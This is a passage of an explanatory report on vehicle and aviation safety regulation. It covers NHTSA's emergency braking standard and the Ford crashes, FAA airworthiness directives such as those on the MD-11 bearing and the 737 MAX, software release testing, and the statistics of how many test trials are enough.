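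In its reply to petitions against the standard, NHTSA (2024) says a car must warn the driver and brake by itself when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, at any speed between 6.2 and 90.1 mph. In track tests at speeds up to 62.2 mph, it must not touch the target. It must also pass two tests for false braking and tell the driver when a fault or a blocked sensor has degraded the system. Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn off automatic braking. On the Mach-E, a driver could disable emergency braking and still use BlueCruise.

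The NTSB found that the circumstances of both Ford crashes, in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night, "are addressed" by the standard. The NTSB describes the requirement as full avoidance up to 62 mph, in darkness as well as daylight. The regulation's text is narrower. Its stopped-vehicle test takes place in daylight and goes up to only 50 mph when the driver does nothing. In the faster runs, up to 62 mph, a robot presses the brake pedal to imitate a driver who brakes too weakly. The tests in the dark use a pedestrian dummy.

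Neither Ford driver touched the brakes, and both crashes happened at night. The standard has a general requirement that cars brake at speeds up to 90.1 mph, but it has no track test of whether a car would brake in time under these conditions.

The NTSB estimated how much that duty might have reduced the impact speed in San Antonio. A car that has to stop from 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet before the obstacle, because it covers about 18 feet while the brakes build up and another 128 feet stopping at 1 g. If the system in the San Antonio car had also started to brake at 146 feet, but from 74 mph, the car would have reached the obstacle at roughly the square root of 74² − 62², or 40 mph, since braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the brake build-up included, the NTSB puts it at about 39 mph.

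That would have made serious or fatal injury much less likely. The NTSB cites a study of US crash data (Doecke et al., 2020) in which the estimated probability of such injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 percent at an impact speed of 74 mph and under 1 percent at 39 mph.

But the calculation holds only if the car starts to brake just as early at 74 mph as at 62, which the standard does not require. Above 62 mph, the standard doesn't specify how much the car must slow down, which is why the NTSB calls the benefit speculative. A car that started braking 0.4 seconds before the Philadelphia impact, and hit the Elantra at 66 mph instead of 72, would seem to have met the requirement. Makers may well use the same software at both speeds, which would preserve some of the benefit, but much of it would be lost if they raise the confidence threshold for braking at higher speeds to avoid false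 alarms.

### The industry's objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the standard in June 2024, and so did Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports car maker. They mainly objected that forbidding any contact with the target was not practicable. No vehicle in NHTSA's 2020 research had met all the requirements. In tests of 2023 models, only one had avoided the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, though not on every run of the hardest test.

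NHTSA answered that this car had come close even though its maker hadn't designed it for the standard, and that it cost less than the average new car. The agency also said it could legally set standards that force carmakers to develop better technology, so it did not need to show that any car on sale already met every requirement. Performance was also improving quickly. In the IIHS test at 43 mph, 10 percent of 2023 models avoided a stationary target on every run, compared with 56 percent of 2024 models.

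I find no fault with the legal argument, but the evidence for it is weaker at the top of the speed range. The IIHS figures only go up to 43 mph, and a car needs about twice the distance to stop from 62 mph.

 Whether the rest of the industry can match the best car at 62 mph by 2029 was, in 2024, largely a forecast.

The petitioners also wanted a car to pass if it succeeded on, for example, five runs out of seven, because the ordinary brake standard allows repeat runs for some of its tests. NHTSA refused, and the arithmetic mostly supports that decision. A car that hits the target one time in five would pass a five-out-of-seven rule about 85 percent of the time, but would complete seven runs without contact only about 21 percent of the time. However, good cars can also fail the stricter rule. A car that fails one run in twenty still has a 30 percent chance of touching the target at least once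 in seven runs, so its maker has to build in a margin.

Toyota and Volkswagen suggested allowing contact at up to 6 mph. NHTSA estimated that this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries and one more death a year among pedestrians. Its data on low-speed injuries were too limited to give a precise figure for collisions between vehicles.

The objection about false braking was the most substantial. To avoid all contact at high speed, a system has to brake earlier, when it has less information, so it may brake unnecessarily more often. The Alliance argued that NHTSA should have tried to quantify this risk. NHTSA called the argument speculative because no petitioner had produced data showing that false braking would increase. But NHTSA had no such data either, and in its cost-benefit analysis it assumed that the rate would stay the same as in today's cars.

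The assumption is less damaging than it sounds, because NHTSA estimated the standard's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, and false braking would have to become much more common to cancel that out. NHTSA also conceded that its two false-braking tests are not comprehensive, and said it would deal with other cases through recalls, as it already does. For this part of the problem, it preferred case-by-case investigation to a required test, arguing that false alarms come in too many forms for a fixed test to cover.

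### The deadline

The Alliance challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026. That March, the Transportation Department had told the court it was preparing to propose a two-year extension.

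That became the November proposal, which would also give small manufacturers until September 2032. The public has 60 days from its publication in the Federal Register to comment, so the 2029 deadline still applies. NHTSA is also asking for data on practicability and on false braking, which it had called a speculative risk two years earlier.

The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". This seems to conflict with the rapid improvement that NHTSA described in 2024. Both could be true if cars have become much better at stopping from 43 mph but still struggle at 62 mph or in poor light, the conditions in which NHTSA says the 2025 models had trouble.

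New cars will still have automatic emergency braking during the delay. All 20 carmakers that signed a voluntary commitment have now fitted it to nearly all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The delay would affect how well the systems have to work. In the statement Perez quotes, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it "particularly confounding" that the Transportation Department was at the same time speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

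A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*, would set a compliance deadline no later than 1 September 2029. If NHTSA's proposal is adopted instead, major carmakers will have to meet a high-speed braking test sixteen years after the NTSB first asked for one.

### What the standard leaves out

Even if it arrives on time, Standard 127 would not test for most of what makes an emergency scene different from an ordinary stopped car. Its target faces the same way as the approaching car, but fire crews often park at an angle across the lanes to shield the people working behind the truck. The approaching car's camera then has to recognise the side of a large vehicle, the kind of shape that the NTSB asked NHTSA to add to its ratings in recommendation H-20-1.

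The test also doesn't include a vehicle ahead that hides the stopped one and then changes lanes at the last moment, which is common on busy roads. Euro NCAP has a similar test for driver assistance, in which the vehicle ahead moves aside two or three seconds before a collision would occur. But the vehicle revealed is moving, the test speed is at most 56 mph, and Euro NCAP has not run the test on any Mach-E, according to the NTSB.

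The NTSB says that if the Philadelphia driver had kept to 45 mph, a car meeting the standard would have been required to avoid the Elantra, "thus preventing the two fatalities". That conclusion is too confident. The Elantra was stopped off-centre on a curve, with a person beside it, and another car had just swerved out of the way. A car could pass a test on a straight track with the target directly ahead and still fail to handle some of these conditions.

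The tests also omit flashing lights, despite experimental evidence that they can interfere with detection. *PaniCar* (2025), by Feldman and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and elsewhere, examined how emergency lighting affects object detectors, the software that picks out cars in a camera image. It covered four detectors, seven commercial driver-assistance products and 14 flashing patterns. With the lights on, a detector's confidence that it was looking at a car fluctuated, sometimes falling below the level needed to report one.

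This resembles what happened in Philadelphia in that a camera can capture a clearly visible vehicle while the software's confidence stays too low for the car to act. The researchers also built a software fix that raised the lowest confidence scores of two of the detectors by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the problem seems at least partly fixable.

The experiments do not establish that flashing lights caused the Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes. Several of the commercial products were dashboard cameras with simple assistance features, and a car's system may combine many frames, or add radar, to determine whether to brake. The two Ford crashes also involved no flashing emergency lights. Still, a test with an unlit dummy car cannot reveal this weakness, and adding a light bar to the dummy would not be expensive.

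Responders set out flares and traffic cones so that drivers slow down or change lanes well before they reach the truck. An emergency braking system that ignored them but stopped the car short of the truck would have worked as intended, even though the car might have hit the cones or a firefighter first. Testing whether a car responds to flares and cones requires a pass mark based on slowing down early, which a braking standard doesn't have.

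NHTSA could add some of these conditions to its existing standard. The standard already lets it test at any speed within a range, so a maker can't tune a car to one speed and ignore the rest. NHTSA could treat the angle of the target and the flashing pattern in the same way. If it could pick any combination, makers would have to prepare for the whole range, even if NHTSA ran only some of the tests. Running them all would be impractical, since five speeds, four angles and 14 patterns make 280 runs without repeats.

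### Testing the assistance system itself

Standard 127 covers automatic emergency braking, the last system to act before a crash. It does not set requirements for how a Level 2 system behaves in the preceding ten seconds, and it would not stop Ford from designing cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph.

In letters sent in April after the Ford crashes, the NTSB (2026) recommended better driver monitoring and crash data, but not another braking test. It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running. It also asked the Transportation Department for guidelines that would set maximum speeds for assistance systems based on what they can do. For example, if a maker could show reliable braking for a stopped vehicle only up to 50 mph, its hands-free steering might have to switch off above that speed. This would irritate drivers on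 highways, but it would give makers a strong commercial reason to improve detection. However, guidelines are voluntary, and setting such a limit would still require a test to show what the system can do.

China has moved towards binding rules for the assistance system as a whole. In September 2025, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory standard for comment on "combined driver assistance", which corresponds roughly to Level 2. The draft called for track and road tests, along with checks that the driver is holding the wheel and watching the road, and proposed a start in 2027. Regulators could then check whether the car slows for a stopped vehicle while the assistance is steering, as well as whether the emergency brake activates at the last moment. China also approves models before they go on sale, so a system that failed a mandatory test should not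 reach customers.

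## How do airworthiness directives turn a known defect into a required inspection?

Approval before sale can't catch a defect that appears only after years of use. The FAA deals with such defects in aircraft through airworthiness directives. Each directive applies to every aircraft of the affected design, including those that have never shown a problem. The FAA was issuing about 250 directives a year when the AD Compliance Review Team, a group of government and industry specialists, examined the system in its *Airworthiness Directives Process Review* (2009).

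### Two findings and an order

Under Part 39, the governing regulation, the FAA can issue a directive only after finding that an aircraft or part has an unsafe condition and that others of the same type design are likely to have or develop it. The second requirement excludes one-off faults, such as a bolt that one mechanic forgot to tighten.

Neither finding requires a crash, a minimum number of reports or a known cause. On one MD-11 freighter, a thrust reverser deployed by itself in flight at low altitude. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. After that one report, the FAA ordered inspections and wiring tests at repeated intervals in AD 2024-24-03 (*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*).

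A directive can also restrict flying. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Canada Limited Partnership* (2026), which takes effect on 14 December, follows engine stalls in freezing fog on the Airbus A220. It adds a prohibition covering certain fog conditions to the flight manual. Pilots must obey the prohibition, but the directive doesn't require engine inspections.

Directives have the force of law, so the FAA normally publishes a proposal and takes comments before issuing one. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, a draft handbook for its staff, lets them skip this step when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. It tells them to do so reluctantly, and never because of their own lack of diligence. In an emergency, the FAA sends the directive straight to known owners and operators, and it binds them on receipt. The FAA can also have a rule take effect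 within weeks while the public is still commenting on it, as it did for the A220.

The aircraft's operator is legally responsible for complying with a directive. Under the eCFR text of Part 39, each flight without the required work is a separate violation. By contrast, a driver who ignores a recall notice can usually keep driving. A directive still applies if the affected part has been modified. If the modification interferes with the required work, the operator must ask the FAA to approve another way of complying.

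Anyone may propose such an alternative, or a different deadline, if it provides "an acceptable level of safety". The operator must wait for the responsible FAA manager to approve it. This allows repair methods other than the one in the directive, but it also creates work for FAA engineers.

### How often to look

Inspection schedules for cracks in metal usually come from damage tolerance analysis, in which engineers assume that a crack will form and calculate how long the structure can survive with it. An FAA witness quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* said the aim is to deal with cracks before they become critical, by inspecting parts or limiting their service life.

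The calculation needs the shortest crack that an inspector can reliably find, the length at which the part could break, and the number of flights it takes to grow from one to the other. The standard growth formula, Paris's law, is

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

where a is the crack's length, N is the number of flights, and C and m are constants measured for the metal. ΔK represents how much the stress at the crack's tip rises and falls during a flight. It increases with the load and with the square root of the crack's length, so long cracks grow faster than short ones. If m is 2, the crack doubles in length over a fixed number of flights. For many aircraft alloys m is higher, and growth accelerates more sharply.

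In an invented example, suppose inspectors can find a crack once it reaches 0.05 inches, the part may break when the crack reaches 0.4 inches, and the crack doubles every 2,000 flights. The crack takes three doublings, or 6,000 flights, to grow from 0.05 to 0.4 inches, so an inspection every 3,000 flights gives inspectors two chances to find it. If each inspection catches 80 percent of such cracks, and one miss doesn't make another more likely, two inspections catch 96 percent.

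If inspectors rely on their eyes alone and can't find a crack shorter than 0.2 inches, the crack only has to double in length after becoming visible to be dangerous. They would then have to look every 1,000 flights to get the same two chances to find it. The inspection interval therefore depends on the method, and requiring an inspection every five years means little unless the rule also specifies how to inspect.

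When there is no crack to measure, engineers can use failure records. A common formula, the Weibull distribution, gives the share of parts that fail by age t as 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β], where η is the age by which about 63 percent have failed and β describes how strongly the risk depends on age. If η is 20,000 flights and β is 3, about 0.8 percent of parts fail by 4,000 flights but only 0.1 percent by 2,000, so replacing parts at 2,000 flights instead of 4,000 prevents most of these failures. If β is 1, an old part is no more likely to fail on its next flight than a new one, so replacing parts by age does not prevent failures.

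Both methods rely on engineers knowing which part will fail and what its failure will do to the parts around it. On the MD-11, Boeing was wrong about what the failure would do to the surrounding parts.

### The MD-11 bearing

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter bound for Honolulu, lost its left engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft climbed to about 30 feet and crashed into an industrial area. The crash killed three crew members and twelve people on the ground, according to Homendy's (2026) *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*.

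At the back of the pylon, two metal lugs hold a bearing, a steel ball inside a steel ring called a race. A bolt through the bearing ties the pylon to the wing. Fatigue cracks had started all the way around the race, along the edge of a lubricant groove on its inner surface. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, fatigue accounted for about 75 percent of the broken surface, and the rest had snapped under load. With the race in two pieces, the lugs cracked and then broke.

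On 8 November, four days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive grounding every MD-11 until its operator had inspected it and made any repairs by an FAA-approved method. On 14 November the agency extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10, older related models with a similar pylon. The published version, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), estimates that the order affected 167 US aircraft. The cause of the accident was still under investigation, but the FAA already had its two findings. By comparison, Tesla's recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its Autopilot inquiry.

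The FAA could act in four days because an engine had fallen off an MD-11. The same part had been breaking on other MD-11s for the previous 23 years, and the FAA had not issued a directive about it. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) gives the fullest account and is the source for most of this table.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A race broke in half and bent a lug | Boeing advised replacing the parts; investigators found no sign of a formal safety review |
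| August 2007 | FedEx reported a broken race to the FAA | Boeing approved a new bearing, apparently unaware that the old one had broken |
| September 2007 | A repair firm found a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft with 6,058 flights | Boeing's safety board decided it was "not a safety issue" |
| May 2008 | Boeing introduced a bearing without the groove | A service letter recommended it but did not mention the cracked lug |
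| By early 2009 | Boeing received three more reports, one of a deformed lug | Boeing updated the letter in 2011, again without mentioning lug damage |
| 2014 | Boeing applied to postpone the first advanced inspection of the lugs | The FAA agreed |
| 2020 to 2022 | Three more bearings failed | No directive followed |

### Why nobody had to inspect it

The FAA never made the first finding, that an unsafe condition existed. Boeing had told the agency that a broken bearing would not cause the lugs to fail. By Boeing's analysis, a crack in a lug would barely grow, and if one lug did break, the other would hold the engine. But the second lug is a reliable backup only if the event that damages the first doesn't damage it too, and a split bearing race can change how the load passes through both.

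Boeing also relied on visual inspections. Mechanics were to look for pieces of the race sticking out beyond the lugs, which happens only after the race has broken all the way round, so the inspection could find a failed bearing but not one about to fail. With checks years apart, some failures would be found too late unless the lugs could survive for years after the bearing broke, as Boeing thought they could. Boeing's normal interval was 60 months for each of two kinds of visual check. UPS used 72 months, and a contractor last carried out the checks on the accident aircraft in 2021, according to AVweb's report on the first day of the NTSB hearing.

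The companies still disagree about what UPS was supposed to do. UPS says Boeing added an improved bearing inspection to the maintenance manual but never to the federally approved schedule that would have made it compulsory. The contractor says UPS asked its mechanics to check only for corrosion. Both point out that in its service letter Boeing called for changes to the bearing inspection but described the existing inspections as sufficient, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026). A service letter is advice, and Flying's *NTSB Focuses on Maintenance Procedures on First Day of UPS Crash Hearing* notes that only a directive obliges an operator to act.

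McDonnell Douglas, which designed both the DC-10 and the MD-11 before Boeing bought it, seems to have taken the bearing more seriously. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company called failure of the race a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin. Boeing concluded the opposite in its 2011 letter.

Requiring closer inspections could introduce a new hazard, because the bearing sits deep inside the pylon and mechanics may have to remove the engine to examine it properly. In 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago after losing an engine, because mechanics had damaged the pylon while refitting it with a forklift. Guzzetti says the airline had removed that engine to inspect the same bearing. This hazard is more a reason to specify how to do the inspection safely than to leave a cracked bearing alone.

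The reports were also scattered. NTSB staff found ten earlier failures, of which operators had reported five only to Boeing, two only to the FAA, two to both, and one to neither. The FAA's database was hard to search for patterns because operators used inconsistent names and codes for the same part. Combined, the reports would have shown three broken races by September 2007, one with a cracked lug beside it.

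The FAA could not easily have investigated every report Boeing sent. Boeing submits about 4,000 a year and classes about half as potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to directives. At that volume, Boeing's own assessment largely determines which cases get close attention. FAA adviser Melanie Violette testified that news of the cracked lug in 2007 never reached the formal review, and that the decision might well have been different if it had. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure, so nobody can check where the reasoning first went wrong.

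The 2014 change may have mattered most for this aircraft. Inspection of the lugs with instruments, rather than by eye, was originally due at 19,900 flights. Boeing proposed raising the limit to 29,260, using a calculation from the aircraft's certification, and the FAA accepted it even though a lug had already cracked on an aircraft with 6,058 flights. The NTSB's preliminary report put the accident aircraft at 21,043 flights, so under the old limit UPS would have had to do this inspection about 1,100 flights before the crash. No one knows whether the lugs had started to crack by then.

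### What has happened since

Once airlines had to inspect the bearings, they found more broken ones. Three of UPS's 26 MD-11s, or about one in nine, had fractured races, and inspectors found another on a DC-10. The failure had appeared in ten scattered reports over two decades, but these inspections were the first real measurement of how common it was, and they took weeks.

In May 2026, six months after the grounding, the FAA approved Boeing's plan for returning the MD-11 to service. Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that FedEx, which had 29 MD-11s, resumed flights that month, while UPS retired its fleet. The new bearing has a thicker outer ring and no groove. FreightWaves' *FedEx’s MD-11 comeback to start with short cargo flight to Miami* reports that Boeing's engineers decided the pylon was safe as long as the bearing did not fracture. The earlier analysis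 had assumed that the pylon was safe even with a fractured bearing.

Airlines must now replace the bearing every 4,000 flights, about two-thirds of the 6,058 flights at which the cracked lug was found in 2007. They must also inspect it every 450 flights, or eight times in a bearing's life, using ultrasound and eddy currents, small electric currents that cracks disturb, according to Air Data News. Boeing again relied partly on the original certification data, which had proved unreliable before, but the frequent inspections mean that safety depends less on its calculation being right.

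An FAA witness told the NTSB that the bearing should count as a principal structural element, a part whose failure could destroy the aircraft. The original certification gave the lugs that status but not the bearing. In an April letter published by his office, Representative Morgan McGarvey, whose district includes Louisville, called for the FAA to go further and ground the MD-11 permanently. The FAA described its November directive as interim and does not appear to have issued a permanent one. The NTSB's final report is due around the end of the year. NTSB member John DeLeeuw has already said of the earlier failures, "We had something here, we just didn’t do anything about it," according to Air Data News.

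### The 737 MAX and the wrong remedy

Regulators can also issue a directive promptly but require too little. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive, AD 2018-23-51, which gave operators three days to add instructions to the flight manual. If the aircraft kept trimming its nose down, pilots were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser (the movable surface at the tail), which included switching off the electric motor that moves it. The directive didn't require software changes or sensor tests, and it didn't mention MCAS by name.

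Within a month, FAA engineers had forecast that if the software stayed as it was, there would be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which they put at about 4,800 aircraft. The House transportation committee made the forecast public in December 2019. Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the forecast was that high even though it assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds.

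The FAA left the directive as it was while Boeing worked on new software. By a rough calculation, the forecast of 15 crashes implied about a 1 percent chance that another MAX would crash in the four and a half months after the Lion Air crash, which helps explain why waiting could have seemed acceptable. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 300 MAXs were flying that winter, so they would have accumulated only about 110 aircraft-years over those months.

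On 10 March 2019, at the end of those four and a half months, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. The estimate was probably too low, although something with a 1 percent chance can happen. The assumption about pilots is the obvious place to look for the error. The Ethiopian crew cut off the electric motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was going so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

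Tesla's recall similarly relied on drivers, trying to make them more attentive without changing how the cars detected stopped vehicles. Instructions and warnings are attractive stopgaps because they are quick to issue. But somebody needs to test whether ordinary pilots or drivers can follow them in the time they have.

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months. The directive that allowed it back, AD 2020-24-02, required operators to install new flight-control software that compares both sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act. They also had to update the display software, reroute some wiring, revise the flight manual, test each aircraft's sensor system and make a check flight before carrying passengers. Separate requirements made simulator training mandatory for pilots. The sensor test and check flight were meant to find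 faults in individual aircraft, while Boeing and the FAA had tested the redesigned software before its approval.

### The MD-80 and the exact wording

In 2008 the difficulty was how strictly to interpret a directive. AD 2006-15-15 required airlines to inspect and secure wire bundles in the wheel wells of MD-80 jets, where a damaged wire could short-circuit and start a fire. In March 2008, after learning that an airline had flown aircraft past the deadline for a structural inspection, the FAA audited all large US carriers' compliance with directives. Inspectors checked 5,628 directives in two phases and found 98 percent compliance.

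Some of the exceptions concerned the MD-80 wiring. Airlines cancelled about 3,450 flights between late March and mid-April while mechanics rechecked the work. The AD Compliance Review Team found a few real cases of noncompliance and some poor workmanship. Much of the rest resulted from unclear manufacturer instructions and conflicting interpretations of them. Whether an aircraft was legal to fly could depend on details such as the spacing of the ties around a wire bundle.

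The team concluded that the system as a whole worked well, but that officials had sometimes used poor judgement. It also thought it odd that even a small departure from a directive can make an aircraft illegal to fly, when airlines can manage many minor departures from the approved design through their maintenance programmes. At one point, just when airlines most needed alternative ways to comply, the FAA stopped approving them because of what the team called "perceived political concerns".

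The reviewers came from the FAA, Boeing, the airlines and their trade association, along with two independent consultants, so their favourable verdict on the overall system is not surprising. Their practical advice was still sound. They recommended that instructions explain their safety purpose and identify the critical steps, and that manufacturers, airlines and the FAA try out the instructions together before release. Manufacturers have since begun to label the steps in their service bulletins that a directive makes compulsory, which leaves airlines some freedom over the others.

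The same approach would suit a braking test. If a rule states that its purpose is to ensure a car stops for a vehicle it has had time to detect, and identifies the test conditions that matter for that purpose, an engineer can tell a trivial deviation from one that invalidates the result. But too much freedom to deviate brings back the problem that led to the 2008 audit, an airline flying aircraft that were overdue for required inspections.

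### Beyond one type design

Under Part 39's second finding, a directive covers only products of the same type design, so it doesn't reach another manufacturer's aircraft with a similar weakness or a new model still being designed. The extension from the MD-11 to the DC-10 was possible because the aircraft belong to one family. Even within a family, somebody has to recognize the connection. The FAA once proposed an inspection of brackets on the rear pylon bulkhead of the DC-10 and MD-10 after one operator found a crack, but its notice did not list the MD-11.

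The FAA can change the certification standards for future designs, as it has done for flight in icing. It also ordered manufacturers to search existing designs for a known type of hazard after TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing 230 people. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre tank, most likely because a short circuit outside the tank sent too much voltage into wiring that led inside it. Other airliners also had wiring and heated vapour in their tanks, so a directive for the 747 alone would not have been enough.

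In 2001 the FAA issued Special Federal Aviation Regulation 88 (SFAR 88). It applied to turbine-powered airliners designed since 1958 that could carry at least 30 passengers or 7,500 pounds of payload. Companies that held approvals for the original designs or for later fuel tank changes had 18 months to review their tank systems for possible ignition sources. They had to consider both single failures and combinations in which one fault stayed hidden until a second occurred. They then had to develop the design changes and maintenance instructions needed to prevent ignition.

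SFAR 88 required each company to look for possible ignition sources in its own fuel tank designs, instead of prescribing one inspection for every aircraft, because the dangerous wire or pump might be in a different place on each model. The reviews found hazards that nobody had recognised, and the FAA then issued directives for individual aircraft types. The rule that introduced SFAR 88 also tightened the certification standard for new tanks.

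The FAA took almost five years after the explosion to issue the regulation. The process also relied on manufacturers to find weaknesses in their own designs, which Boeing failed to do on the MD-11. The FAA later decided that no review would find every ignition source, and in 2008 it required many airliners to have systems that make the vapour in their tanks less flammable.

A similar order for driver assistance could have required every carmaker to explain when its system ignores stationary vehicles and to show that something else would stop the car. Ford would have had to defend its 65 mph cut-off before the two fatal crashes. NHTSA did write to other carmakers in 2021, but it asked only for information.

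### Applying this to software

A directive can address a software defect if regulators know which version is at fault. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down in flight, and Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent software release. On 28 November European regulators issued an emergency directive that affected about 6,000 aircraft worldwide. Most only needed to go back to the previous release, which took a few hours, and airlines finished nearly all of them within days. Waymo could also have gone back to its earlier software when vehicles running its August 2025 release started driving past school buses, provided the older version didn't have faults that the new one had fixed.

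Aircraft inspection intervals don't suit driving software, because metal cracks a little more with each flight and software doesn't wear out. Code that stopped correctly for a school bus once will do so again in identical conditions. It can fail when a developer changes it or when conditions change, for example because a city buys fire trucks with a new pattern of lights. Regulators should therefore require a test with each release and an occasional retest of unchanged software. Software engineers already rerun regression tests after every change to check that old faults haven't returned.

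Testing each vehicle would also be mostly unnecessary. UPS had to inspect 26 aircraft to find three broken bearings because each aircraft had aged differently. Robotaxis with the same hardware and software share the same fault, so a test of one or two cars covers thousands. Each car would still need to be checked for damaged cameras or badly aligned sensors, just as every 737 MAX needed a sensor test in addition to the new software.

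Prior approval of every change would be much harder to copy. An approved repair took six months for the MD-11 and 20 months for the MAX. A company that updates its software every few weeks can't wait that long for each release, and the delay would also hold up safety fixes. A regulator could let releases go ahead once the developer has passed the required tests and filed the results, and require prior approval only for software that has already failed on the road.

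An airline decides whether its aircraft flies and arranges the maintenance, so it makes sense to hold the airline responsible. A Tesla owner can't inspect or rewrite Autopilot, so for that kind of product the legal duty would also have to move to the developer. Developers who publish AI models for anyone to download can't withdraw a faulty version from everyone who has a copy, so an obligation on the businesses that run the model could be the only one with any effect.

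Developers who run the same braking test before every release will learn which scenes it contains, and may settle for a fix that works only on those scenes. Crack inspections don't have this problem, because repeatedly examining a bearing with ultrasound doesn't make its cracks harder to find. For software, the regulator would have to vary the scenes and withhold some of them until the day of the test.

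## When does a targeted test tell more than a general one?

How much a regulator gains from a targeted test depends on how much of the product's total risk comes from the failure in question. For a car, the risk per mile is a sum over all the situations it meets:

risk = Σ eᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ

Here eᵢ is how often the car encounters situation i per mile, pᵢ is the chance that it fails in an encounter, and sᵢ is the severity, for example the average number of deaths per failure. A targeted test measures pᵢ well for one situation. A general test reflects the whole sum, including situations nobody thought of, but engineers may drive for months without encountering a rare one.

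Suppose a driverless car meets an emergency vehicle stopped in its lane once every 50,000 miles, hits 1 percent of them, and kills one person in every ten of these crashes (all three figures are invented). Over 100 million miles, the car would meet 2,000 such vehicles, hit 20 and kill two people. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives the death rate for all US driving in 2013 as 1.09 per 100 million miles. This one failure would therefore kill almost twice as many people per mile as all crashes by human drivers, so a pass mark of stopping 99 times out of 100 would be far too low for this car.

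### How many trials are enough

If a car fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that p is below 1 percent, engineers need enough clean trials that a car with a 1 percent failure chance would pass them all less than 5 percent of the time. That takes 299 trials, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Dividing 3 by the failure chance gives approximately the number of trials needed. If the rule allows one failure, the number rises to 473.

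Seven clean runs, the number in the carmakers' proposal to NHTSA, are much weaker evidence. At the same confidence level, they rule out only a failure chance above about 35 percent.

At three runs an hour, 299 runs would take about 100 hours on a test track. A car that meets a stopped emergency vehicle every 50,000 miles in ordinary driving would need about 15 million miles to get the same number of trials. A test fleet of 100 cars, averaging 25 mph day and night, would take about eight months to drive that far. Waymo's robotaxis, which covered two million miles a week in late 2025, would take less than eight weeks, but the public would bear the risk of each trial.

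Kalra and Paddock did the same kind of calculation for deaths. To be 95 percent confident that a driverless car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years with that fleet of 100. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to make the same comparison for those rates.

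The targeted question is harder to answer than the gap between 15 million and 275 million miles suggests, because the 1 percent failure chance in the earlier example was too high. To bring deaths from that failure down to 0.1 per 100 million miles, the car would have to fail in fewer than 0.05 percent of encounters. Showing this takes about 6,000 trials without a failure. Ordinary driving would take 300 million miles to produce that many encounters. Running them on a track would take 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, which is expensive but possible. A developer could run many of the trials in simulation if it had shown that the simulator reproduces what the sensors detect.

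Checking whether an old fault has come back takes far fewer trials than a general test. If the faulty software failed one run in five, 14 clean runs are enough to be 95 percent confident that the new version fails less often than that. Each new release can therefore have a short targeted test, with a long general one only occasionally.

All these figures are best cases. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, defends such calculations as useful for exposing overoptimistic claims, but notes that they assume nothing changes while the evidence builds up. A software update breaks that assumption. The contributor also objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except the miles it has driven, although no developer would put one on the road without earlier evidence of its safety. Counting that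 evidence is more realistic, but strong claims remain hard to prove, and the final level of confidence depends heavily on how confident one could be before the driving began.

### When trials repeat each other

The 299 trials have to be independent, and on a test track they often aren't. Engineers may use the same dummy truck at the same angle on the same afternoon. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) analyses programs that always give the same result for the same input. Running such a program 299 times on the same input provides no more information than running it once.

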